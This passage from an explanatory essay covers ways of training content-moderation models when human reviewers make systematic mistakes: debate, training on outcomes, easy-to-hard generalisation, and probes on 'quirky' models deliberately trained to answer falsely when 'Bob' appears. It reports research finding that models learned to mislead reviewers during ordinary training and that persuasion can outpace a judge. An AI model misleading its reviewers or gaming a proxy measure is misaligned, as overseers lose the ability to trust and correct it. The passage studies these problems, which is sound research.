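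A human judge decides the debate, so the method still counts as emulating human judgement. But the judge sees only the points the models raise. If the developer trains the models to win, their persuasive skill may grow faster than the judge's ability to resist it, as happened in Wen's experiments, which did not use debate.

### Waiting for the outcome

Some judgements are predictions, and events eventually show whether they were right. Agudo and colleagues cite RisCanvi, a system that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagreed with its assessments only 3.2% of the time, which would look like strong approval to anyone who used their decisions as labels. But only about 18% of the prisoners it classified as high risk reoffended, a weakness that years of human confirmation had not revealed.

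Outcomes can also be misleading, because earlier decisions affect which ones we observe. Prisoners with a high-risk label may stay in prison longer or get more supervision, and some of them might have reoffended otherwise. The platform never learns how people would have responded to a comment it removed straight away. It could leave up a small random sample of borderline replies and see whether recipients answer or report them, but it couldn't reasonably do this with credible threats.

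Training on outcomes replaces human judgement with a measurement. This is an improvement when the question is factual, such as whether the friend had asked for the man's exact words, but it doesn't settle how much offence a platform should tolerate. If the platform counts replies as a sign that a comment was acceptable, the system may learn to keep the comments that provoke the most replies.

### Training on cases that people can check

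The last approach is to train the model only on cases that reviewers can judge correctly, and rely on it to apply the same standard elsewhere. For quoted slurs, these would be comments that include "he called me", or replies whose thread reviewers have read. The developer hopes that a model with access to every thread will apply what it learns to the woman's reply, which reviewers would misjudge.

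Christiano and colleagues constructed their counterexample to this strategy, but experiments give some grounds for optimism. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) found that language models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. However, the truth and the expected answer were always the same in those tests, so the easy labels didn't reward models for imitating a human mistake.

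In a closer test of the problem, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise true answers in prompts without that name. On prompts with "Bob", the best type of probe recovered 89% of the difference in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts. On questions harder than those used to train it, it recovered 75%. The models evidently still held usable information about the true answers while giving false ones.

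The researchers in that study introduced the errors on purpose, with a clear signal for when to make them. Wen and colleagues tested probes on models that had learned to mislead reviewers as a by-product of ordinary training, and found that a method that had worked on deliberately altered models did not work on these models. A probe that succeeds in a designed experiment may therefore fail on the mistakes a platform would actually have.

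A developer can test whether a model copies a mistake that reviewers share by using a small set of cases that reviewers usually get wrong and whose correct answers are known. Suppose the platform finds 20 replies that repeat someone else's slur, confirms from the threads what each writer meant, and keeps the replies out of training. A model that reports the truth should leave nearly all of them up, while one that predicts what uninformed reviewers would say should remove nearly all of them, so these 20 replies can distinguish the two models even when a million ordinary comments can't. But the platform can build this test only for a mistake that somebody has already noticed, and a model that passes may still copy the reviewers' other mistakes.
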